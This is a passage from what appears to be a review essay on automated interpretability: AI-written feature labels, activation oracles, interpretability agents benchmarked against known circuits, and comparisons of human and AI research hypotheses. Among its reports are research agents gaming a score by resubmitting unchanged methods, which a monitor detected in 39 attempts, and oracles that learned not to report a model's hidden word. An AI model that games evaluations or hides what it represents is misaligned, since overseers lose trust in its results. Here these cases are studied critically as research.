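The comparison favours the AI because Choi and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose each AI label from 25 candidates, while people don't always write labels with the score in mind, as EleutherAI notes.

Human labels share some of the faults. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82.1 percent shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features in 18 layers. Each of those labels may be true, but a claim that a model "uses the plural nouns feature" could refer to any of the 101, and a detection test would not reveal the problem. The collection covers many grammatical features, so it probably overstates how common shared labels are. McCann proposes testing whether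 a label distinguishes its feature from the most similar ones.

Having people check AI-written labels doesn't help much if they see the same texts the AI saw. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues report in *Beyond Top Activations* that crowdsourced checks typically use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Someone checking the label "the word 'stop'" this way would miss a text containing "bus stop" if the neuron didn't activate strongly on it.

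A high score is fair evidence that a label describes when a feature is strongly active in ordinary text. It is weak evidence that the label is neither too broad nor too narrow, and almost no evidence that the label describes what the feature does. High-scoring labels may still be good enough for searching millions of features for a few worth studying, because a bad label wastes only a little time. A researcher who wants to base a conclusion on one label needs to look for counterexamples and intervene on the feature, whether a person or an AI wrote the label.

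### Activation oracles

A label describes one component across many texts. By contrast, an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations on a particular text, so a researcher can ask it what those activations represent. The "investigator" in Barez's proposal for auditing a medical model is a tool of this kind.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how one works. They run the target model on a prompt and record its activity *h* in one layer at the last ten tokens. The oracle is usually a copy of the same model with extra training. It receives a question along with ten placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers change its own activity *r* to

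*r* + *s*‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖,

where *s* is usually 1. This adds the direction of the target's activity, rescaled to the size of the oracle's own. It is the same operation as steering, but its purpose is to pass information to the oracle.

Free answers are harder to score than labels, and they go wrong in more ways. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems. First, oracles hallucinate, giving specific but false answers. Second, they give answers too vague to refute. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the free answers were too generic to check. Third, an oracle may infer the surrounding text from the activity and answer from that, which reveals nothing a reader of the text couldn't have guessed.

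Bauer and colleagues made the oracle's answers less vague by training it on questions about what a model would reason next and by feeding it several layers at once. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435 and the score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The improved oracles still hallucinate often. Making oracles more specific also causes more of their errors to count as hallucinations, because a vague answer can't be shown to be wrong.

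Users could tolerate frequent errors if an oracle's stated confidence showed which answers were likely to be wrong. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Four oracles named the word correctly between 22 and 43 percent of the time, and their confidence ratings were useless for identifying the errors. One oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time and was right on 22 percent of the samples.

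Asking the oracle the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up was a much better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence. In one case, its stated confidence was 100 percent for both a right answer and a wrong one, but the right answer came up in 75 percent of the samples and the wrong one in 10 percent. Bauer and colleagues found something similar on a secret-word task. Accuracy was 46.6 percent overall, but 94.3 percent on the 19.4 percent of items where at least eight of ten samples agreed.

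The best results came from giving the oracle a list of 20 possible words and measuring how probable it found each one. Accuracy rose to between 53 and 65 percent, so the oracles had information that their free answers left out. Unfortunately, as Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no such list. (Whether oracles help AI agents to carry out audits is a separate question.)

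Agreement between samples may not catch an oracle that has learned to leave something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that training an oracle on a model's activity would make it better at reading that model. They trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each model. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. An oracle trained on a model with a different hidden word did so 71 percent of the time, and one trained on a model with the same hidden word only 35 percent.

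A simple classifier could still identify the word from the oracle's internal activity, and undoing the extra training in some of the middle layers made the oracle more likely to say it. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" and "moon" oracles each tended to miss their own word. The oracles were often confident in the wrong word, so repeated sampling could well have produced the same wrong answer each time.

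These experiments used one fairly small model and five words, and the effect was weaker in models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. Still, they are a reason for caution with an oracle adapted to the model under study. If its answers omit a concept, the model may not be using that concept, or the oracle may have learned not to report it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the oracle on concepts they know the model is using, or by comparing it with an oracle trained differently.

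## Tests of agents against known circuits and expert answers

An agent that chooses its own experiments can go wrong in more ways than a model that labels a feature from a list of examples. It can also pick the wrong test, write faulty code or misread a result. To measure how often that happens, researchers need reference answers. They have taken these from networks they built themselves, the judgement of experts who studied the same components, and published papers.

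### The first agents

Agents of this kind go back to *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a project at MIT. The researchers wrote more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of a neural network, and let language models investigate them by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. One function imitated a neuron that responds to road transport. GPT-4 found that "car" scored 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41 and "boat" close to 0, and correctly concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles.

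GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. It often started by testing simple words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to *The New York Times*. On functions that detect a concept, it succeeded 56 percent of the time without any starting words and 89 percent of the time when given ten, two of them relevant. It did equally well with those ten words and no experiments. Experiments helped more on functions that map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, where they raised its success rate from 74 to 92 percent.

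An agent can run a good experiment and still misread the results. In one transcript, GPT-4 tested a numerical function at every whole number from −50 to 50. The output fell from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, but GPT-4 reported that the drop came between −6 and 0.

The scoring method also made a large difference. On functions that rearrange text, GPT-4's code reproduced the function exactly only 23 percent of the time. Its verbal descriptions of the same functions scored 82 percent on a test where another model used the description to pick the right example out of three. A loose description is often enough to pick the right one. These results are for a 2023 model, but later tests had the same problems with starting points, misreadings and lenient scoring.

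*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent that does similar work on image models. MAIA can find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, and edit images to see whether the neuron still responds, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt. The researchers built 85 artificial neurons that respond to known features and had human experts label a quarter of them using the same tools as MAIA. Judges who could see the correct answer preferred MAIA's label to the expert's in 53 percent of comparisons.

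That suggests this task can be handed over with almost no loss of trust, at least for simple visual concepts and about 20 neurons. The researchers still recommended human supervision, because MAIA tended to confirm its own hypotheses and draw conclusions from small samples. To partly correct for this, MAIA could ask a fresh copy of its model, which had no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the images.

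Experiments also cost more than labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues reran MAIA with a newer model, describing 100 neurons cost $65 in one network and $116 in another. The first run produced no description for 10 to 20 percent of the neurons. Transluce's labels for a language model had cost less than $5 per 100.

### Small circuits with built-in answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) extended this approach from single functions to circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, starts from short programs for simple tasks, such as reporting what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". A compiler turns each program into a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) in which every part has a known role. Compiled networks have weights unlike those of ordinary networks, so researchers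 building an earlier benchmark had retrained them to look more ordinary while keeping each role in the same part of the network. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components in 84 of these retrained networks back to the programs and wrote down what each component does.

They also tagged each component with one of five roles. An indicator detects a property of a token, an aggregator summarises many positions, a router moves information between positions, a mapper transforms each position separately, and a combiner merges several signals.

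Their agent, HyVE (short for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), receives the list of components and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It studies one component at a time, in a loop:

1. **Observe.** The agent writes and runs code that records the component's activity without changing it.
2. **Hypothesise.** It states a testable claim about what the component does. It hasn't yet seen the five tags, so they can't steer its thinking.
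3. **Validate.** It designs a causal intervention, writes down the result it expects if the claim is true, runs the test, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the claim. Its instructions are to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

If a hypothesis is refuted, the agent forms a new one, up to a limit of three. Once it has studied every component, it assigns the tags, writes the final descriptions and works out what task the whole network performs.

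The loop worked well on the "x" network, whose first component, an MLP, marks each token as "x" or not "x". HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the component's output for "x" differed from its output for other letters by about 2.65, while the outputs for other letters differed from one another by less than 0.1. It guessed that the component was an "x" detector and tested this by replacing the output for an "x" with the output for another letter, and vice versa. The network's answers shifted almost exactly as if the letters had changed.

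Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models each marked the descriptions as 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). The researchers kept the lower mark for each description and rescaled the average. People who marked a sample mostly agreed with the result.

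The tags are easier to guess than they look, because in this benchmark only attention heads are aggregators or routers, only MLPs have the other three tags, and a component's name shows whether it is a head or an MLP. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64 percent. HyVE had no information about which tags were common, so it couldn't have used this rule deliberately, but the rule's score makes HyVE's 79 percent less impressive than it seems when compared with the 20 percent expected from picking among the five tags at random.

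An agent can also identify the whole task from the example inputs and outputs it sees, without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77 percent of the time. But it performed a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The description scores, which are harder to raise by guessing, are much lower.

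### Good hypotheses and weak tests

HyVE's hypotheses were mostly reasonable. For a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers used a scale of 0 to 2 to rate how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94. On the same scale, two raters gave lower marks to the plans for testing those hypotheses: 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen.

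The second component of the "x" network is an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far and averages their "x" signals, which gives the fraction. One of the agents' descriptions was that the head attends more to the "x" tokens, which can't be right because the extra weight would push the average above the true fraction. One plan for testing this head was to replace its output with an average value and measure the effect on the network's answers. This plan is weak because the head would matter whichever way it spread its attention, so the test couldn't show which description is correct.

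Agents also need working code to carry out a good plan. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed, often because it got array dimensions wrong or misused the helper library. It left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often missed part of the hypothesis.

The evidence about code failures is solid because crashes are easy to count. The ratings of the plans are weaker evidence because they cover only 17 components and the two raters' agreement was a modest 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

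Removing the validation stage lowered task accuracy by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, and description scores by at most 0.07. Agents still need to validate their claims, though. Researchers score the benchmark against answers they already have, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as a well-tested claim. On a network that nobody has explained, a reader needs the test to distinguish between them.

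The benchmark is also easier than real research. HyVE started with a list of the correct components, and the circuits contain fewer than two components on average, compared with 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. HyVE cost only $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit with the three commercial models.

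### Searching for a feature that experts had chosen

HyVE has to explain components that somebody else found. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Yuqiao Tan, He and colleagues tested whether an agent can find such components itself. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, and has to choose the feature that best represents it from the 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It writes its own test texts, and a tool returns the features most active on them or measures candidates that the agent names. Ten agents attempted each of 20 searches three times.

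The benchmark compares each choice with a feature that experts had selected, using three scores. Selectivity is

100 × (2*A* − 1),

where *A* is the probability that a text expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a control text does. The controls include difficult cases, such as English sentences about the Portuguese language. The steering score is

100 × (*T* − *T*₀) / 4,

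where *T* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the steered output expresses the concept. *T*₀ is the rating without steering or with a random direction, whichever is higher. Negative values count as zero for both scores. The third score, rank, depends on how prominent the feature is among all the features active on the relevant texts.

Kimi K3 was the best agent for selectivity, scoring 92.91 compared with 98.92 for the experts' features. These scores correspond to *A* values of roughly 0.965 and 0.995. Grok 4.6 was the best agent for steering but scored only 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. Its features raised the rating by about 1.3 points out of 4, and the experts' features by 2.3.

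Neither comparison is quite fair. The researchers checked the experts' features on the same texts they later used to score everyone, which probably inflated the experts' selectivity scores. For steering, the agents couldn't try out a feature because their tool reported only activity, and, as with labels, what activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. At least one expert feature, the one for cats, came from a public collection of features already used for steering. But the experts also chose most of their features by looking at activity, so the agents' inability to test steering can't explain the whole gap.

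Some failures were not caused by missing tools. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but the feature it submitted was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). Steering with that feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The activity was 70.25, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report. When the evaluators steered Gemma with that feature and asked it to introduce itself, it produced a rambling patient history.

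The agents could also interpret their results well. Opus 5 found a promising feature for cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and saw strong responses to both. It correctly concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", and chose the experts' feature instead. These cases show more about what the mistakes look like than how common they are, but they suggest that designing a good comparison and interpreting it correctly are separate skills. Searching more didn't make up for poor interpretation either. Gemini 3.8 Flash used its tool about 21 times per search and Kimi K3 about five times, but Kimi had the better overall score.

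The experts' choice is not always the best one for steering a model. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a different feature that separated the texts perfectly and scored 88.75 for steering, slightly above the experts' 85. That feature's overall score was only 64, against 95 for the experts' feature, because it was weakly active. It ranked about 643rd on Portuguese texts, on average, while the experts' feature ranked 13th.

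### Matching published explanations

To test agents on ordinary language models, Haklay and colleagues used six circuits, ranging from 8 to 64 heads, that had already been explained in published papers. Another language model, GPT-5, read each description the agent produced and picked the published description that matched it best. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the researchers' single-pass system.

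The scoring is so coarse that it might have missed what the agent's experiments added, though they may have added nothing. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a system that gave every head that group's description would match 62.5 percent of them. A circuit that compares years has only two groups.

Scoring an agent by whether its answer matches a published description can miss both new findings and errors. In its work on head 9.9, the name mover from the indirect-object circuit, the agent replaced the people in the sentence with a company and its client, and concluded that the head works only for human names. That claim is new and testable. The agent also reported that patching in the head's activity from another sentence did not transfer the specific name, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the head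 copies whichever name it attends to. A judge choosing from six published descriptions would probably still pick "name mover", so neither the new claim nor the likely error would affect the score.

A mismatch is ambiguous too, because the published description may be the one that is wrong, as the agent's experiments sometimes suggested.

### Memory and guesswork

Matching a published answer is even weaker evidence if the agent has already read the paper. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to recall the indirect-object circuit without web access, it correctly identified by number the three main name mover heads and the four heads that redirect their attention, but got a couple of other entries wrong. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

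A researcher checking for memorisation by reading the agent's transcripts could easily have missed it. The agent never wrote that it recognised the task, it mostly did not use the paper's vocabulary, and it still got some heads wrong.

An agent can also reach the published explanation by informed guessing. Claude said that it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, but from one example sentence it outlined an algorithm much like the published one. Few circuits have published explanations, and most of those perform tasks with an obvious solution, so a capable model can often guess what the parts should do. We can learn little about an agent's experiments from a correct answer that it guessed or remembered.

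To find out whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled the numbers in each result and gave the agent the mixture

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled,

with α ranging from 0 to 1. An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every value. Accuracy held up until α reached about 0.7 and then fell sharply, for both the agent and the single-pass system.

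The fall in scores shows that memory alone can't explain them. The flat part is harder to interpret, since the signal may survive a lot of noise. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on Mary. At α = 0.7, the original result still contributes 0.27 to Mary in every sentence, while the shuffled part puts 0.63 on an arbitrary word. If that word changes from sentence to sentence, Mary still stands out when the agent compares ten sentences. But the agent could also be using memory to make up for the noise.

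The experiment also can't rule out that an agent combines recall with evidence. It might remember that name movers exist, notice that head 9.9 behaves like one, and stop there. Heavy noise would still worsen its results, because it would be using the evidence, but it would have skipped the hard part, which is thinking of the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object tasks out of their benchmark for this reason. The circuits they included are much less famous, though the networks and programs behind them were already public.

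### Checking the groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no reference answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model.

An attention head has two sets of weights that researchers can swap separately. One set, called KQ, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other, called OV, determines what information it carries from them. The researchers swap one set between two heads and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). They then do the same with the other set. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

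*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

For example, head 9.9 copies a name, while head 10.7 attends to similar tokens but lowers the score of the name it finds. Swapping their KQ weights should change little, but swapping their OV weights should change a lot, so the distance would correctly separate them.

These distances can be used to score any grouping of heads. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). Scores approach 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and a head's score falls below zero when it is closer on average to another group than to its own.

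Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, higher than the random ones and usually lower than the published ones. The agent's results varied a lot between runs. On a circuit that completes acronyms, its best run scored 0.30, above the published grouping's 0.16. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones.

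The check is useful for choosing between several runs of the same agent, but it tests only the grouping, not the descriptions. An agent that grouped the three name movers together but called them "punctuation heads" would get the same score as one that labeled them correctly.

### What agreement with each kind of answer establishes

Researchers can measure a real error rate only on networks they built, because they know what each component does. That rate applies to networks about as simple as those. It also doesn't yet show whether agents are less trustworthy than people, because Khan and colleagues compared HyVE only with other AI systems. A description score of 0.59 would be alarming if graduate students with the same tools scored 0.95, but encouraging if they scored 0.6.

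Comparisons with experts can supply that missing number, but only if the experts and the agent work under the same conditions. The MAIA study came close to this, since its experts used the agent's tools and the judges knew the right answer. In SAEScientist-Bench, by contrast, the experts' features had already passed a check on the scoring texts. When the right answer isn't known, a disagreement between an agent and an expert also doesn't show which of them is wrong.

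Published findings are useful because they come from naturally trained models, where the components are messier and the circuits larger. But they are the weakest of the three as a test of an agent's research, because the agent can match them from memory or by guessing. Using circuits published after the agent's model was trained would rule out memory, but the agent could still guess.

To measure the loss of trust directly, researchers could give people and agents the same constructed circuits, tools and time, and have judges grade the descriptions without knowing who wrote them. The judges should also grade the validation plans, because an agent working on an unexplained network has no known answer that would reveal a weak test.

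## Comparisons of human and AI hypotheses

In the tests with reference answers, agents mostly proposed reasonable hypotheses, but people had already decided which circuit or concept the agents should explain. In new research, someone also has to decide what is worth testing. One argument for leaving hypotheses to people is that they make this decision better than agents do. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to that claim, although most concern other kinds of research.

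### Hypotheses from comparing two sets of outputs

A language model can form hypotheses about a network just by comparing two sets of its outputs. Zhong and colleagues developed the method for texts in general in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). Suppose researchers have found a feature and don't know what it does. They collect a network's ordinary answers to some prompts, then its answers while they steer it with the feature. A language model reads a sample of both and suggests, say, 20 ways in which the steered answers differ, such as "apologises to the user". A second model then reads fresh answers one at a time, without knowing which set they came from, and judges whether each description fits. A description's score is

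P(fits a steered answer) − P(fits an ordinary answer).

If 48 percent of the steered answers contain an apology and 12 percent of the ordinary ones do (invented figures), the score is 0.36.

With 20 descriptions, one may score well by luck. Suppose none of them is related to the feature, each fits 30 percent of all answers, and the second model reads 100 answers from each set. The standard error of a score is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.065, and the best of 20 independent scores is typically about 0.12. To avoid being misled, researchers can pick the best description on one batch of answers and report its score on another.

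Someone still has to choose which outputs to compare, and the method describes a change without explaining how the network produced it. A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about what some part of the network computes. To propose a good one, a model needs information about what other researchers have found and which experiments are possible.

### A system that proposes mechanisms

The system in *Mechanist* needs only a topic from its user. It draws on a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from 26 fields, and divides the work among four agents. A hypothesis agent searches the literature and proposes what to test. An experiment agent chooses the data, the model and one or more of the 32 methods in the system's library, and runs the experiment. A verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments, and tests whether a supported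 conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes. If the conclusion doesn't hold, an iteration agent sends either the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision, with the help of a review by GPT-5.4.

The researchers compared Mechanist's hypotheses with those of Claude Code and AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. All three systems ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received the same broad requests, such as improving the safety of language models from an interpretability perspective. Each wrote ten hypotheses in each of four areas. GPT-5.6-sol, another language model, rated the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and gave Mechanist's the highest average rating on each.

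This is some evidence that access to the literature and a structured process improve an agent's hypotheses. It doesn't show how the agent's hypotheses compare with a researcher's, because no person wrote a competing hypothesis or rated the agent's. The hypotheses also covered a wider range of ideas with the knowledge graph than without it, but a wider range can include more bad ideas.

Three human experts scored experiments that Mechanist and Claude Code ran to test claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system was given only the claim, without the paper or its code. Mechanist received 87.2 percent for its use of data, 83.3 percent for experimental design, 92.2 percent for execution and 86.5 percent for analysis, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code on each. Its lowest score was for design, which was also a weak point for HyVE. Mechanist's average on safety topics was lower,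 at 67.4 percent.

Human researchers supplied the hypotheses in these reproductions, and all of them had held up well enough to publish. The scores are therefore good evidence that an agent can test somebody else's idea, but they are less informative about how often it would reject a false one.

### The belief heads

The system's most detailed finding concerns how models separate facts from people's beliefs. A model may have learned that the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey. If the prompt adds that James believes it was in Los Angeles, the model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final was, or "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it was. Earlier research had reported such confusions, and the hypothesis agent proposed that they come from interference between two competing computations.

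To test this in Pythia-1B, a small open model, the system ranked the attention heads by their importance for each kind of question and set the activity of the top ones to zero. The accuracies were:

| | Where was the final? | What does James believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Without head 4.1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Without heads 7.5, 9.1 and 12.1 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Removing random heads had little effect. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next token, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05 without head 4.1 and to 8.23 without the other three, so removing these heads did not broadly damage the model.

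This is strong evidence that the two groups of heads push the model towards different answers, but weaker evidence that they have anything to do with belief. Without the three later heads, the model mostly answers "Los Angeles" to both questions. This would be expected if head 4.1 copies an answer from the prompt and the later heads override it with a remembered fact. In that case, removing the later heads would have the same effect if "Los Angeles" came from a misprinted poster and the prompt never mentioned James. However, removing head 4.1 slightly lowered the model's accuracy at saying where the final was, which counts against this explanation because removing a copying head should raise it. A more direct test would be to ask the model what the poster says, with and without head 4.1.

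The system also improved the models by using a small classifier to recognise the type of question and then amplifying the matching heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while a hint in the prompt raised it by at most 3.1 points. This shows that the heads are useful for control, but amplifying a copying head would also improve answers about James's beliefs.

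It matters little to readers that an AI proposed this hypothesis, because anyone can test it by downloading Pythia-1B and removing head 4.1. They should be more careful about the name "belief head", which the ablations don't fully support, though a human researcher could easily have overinterpreted the results in the same way.

Another of the system's findings extended work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. The system trained a model on an unsafe model's answers about laboratory safety, keeping only the answers that passed a safety filter. The new model gave unsafe answers to 48.6 percent of questions that combined text and images, compared with 18.3 percent for a model trained on a normal model's safe answers. The result is worrying, and the experiment was a good idea. But as with the belief heads, people had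 already discovered the basic phenomenon, and the AI proposed an extension of it.

### Automated researchers against experienced people

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) directly compares human and AI ideas for alignment training. The study tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and saw one another's results. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if any one of them did not improve.

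For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The result is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs. The agents' score for each failure is also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with only about four human ideas. If the agents' ideas were no better than the researchers', and all were independent draws from the same pool, the agents would have the best idea for a given failure with probability 150 / 154.3, or 97 percent, and for all seven failures about 82 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a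 direct comparison, and conclude that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match.

Their other experiment is more informative about human hypotheses. They gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The agents with a human idea had to try it first but could abandon it later. A bad idea therefore did little harm, but a very good one should still have helped. On average, the two groups did about equally well.

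Both groups, though, had read a survey of the published literature, which was full of human ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach published in 2023. When the researchers removed the literature review from one run, the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each condition had only one run, but the drop suggests the main result means only that one more human idea didn't help agents that already had access to hundreds.

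### Why a benchmark makes hypotheses less important

The main reason to doubt that the result carries over to interpretability is that an explanation of a network fails its purpose if it is wrong, even if it scores well. A training method that reduces deception, by contrast, is useful even if nobody knows why it works.

Agents also learn much more from a benchmark than from a typical interpretability experiment. On a benchmark, an agent can adjust a method that closes 10 percent of the gap until it closes 15. But if an agent guesses that head 9.9 detects punctuation, a failed test does little to help it discover that the head copies names. The agent needs a different idea, so the quality of its hypotheses matters more in these experiments.

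Chen and colleagues also kept the test data away from their agents, but a monitor still detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. An interpretability agent usually writes its own test sentences, so it could do much the same by changing the sentences until a head behaves as predicted, and there would be no repeated submission to detect. Using a single metric adds to the problem. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and many circuit studies, including the one on indirect objects, rely mainly on one metric.

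Interpretability researchers could borrow part of the set-up by asking agents to predict the effects of interventions that someone else has chosen and kept hidden. This would suit claims about what an attention head does. It would be harder to arrange for judgements about which behaviour deserves an explanation. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research generally, a mistake can look convincing to everyone who checks it, and the same applies to these judgements.

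### Choosing between research proposals

Where no benchmark exists, someone has to read the ideas and choose between them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well language models make this choice for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

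The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated the human rate at 77 percent, using the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The models were released between about October 2025 and August 2026, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with each new release.

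With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 70 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals. The gap between 60 and 77 percent is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

Noise in the labels also hides part of the gap. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it independently with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree with probability

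*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which equals 0.77 when *q* is about 0.87. By the same reasoning, a model that matches the labels 60 percent of the time finds the right answer about 64 percent of the time. The difference would then be 23 points. All this assumes that agreement comes from being right, however, and researchers who share a mistaken view about which techniques work will agree as well. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded.

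The human advantage also depends on how people reach their judgements. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53 percent of proposals written for the same question, barely above chance. Only strongly confident judgements made after a discussion clearly beat chance, at 68 percent. The figure of 77 percent comes from also requiring a large difference in scores and comparing proposals across questions. In comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss anything. The post's author accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models could not search the web.

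Some of the models' errors look correctable. The models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. They also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the research question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. On 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 percent. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall 60 percent, Fable 5 got about a quarter of the remaining 18 right. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

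Those few pairs are the closest to the choice an interpretability researcher usually faces, between several hypotheses about the same head or behaviour. There are far too few of them to settle anything, and the proposals came from three research areas, none of which was interpretability. But they are a reason not to let a model rank its own hypotheses and discard all but the top one. They are also a reason to trust the ratings of Mechanist's hypotheses less, because GPT-5.6-sol gave those ratings and was one of the models that did no better than guessing on these pairs.

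Studies of other fields have found different weaknesses in how models choose research. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals in four research areas, written from the literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

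Resemblance to human papers is a doubtful measure of quality because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this problem with a review by experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI. In their ratings, the AI proposals trailed the human ones most on expected success, and the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. These ratings are still opinions, but expected success is the quality that matters most when a test is expensive.

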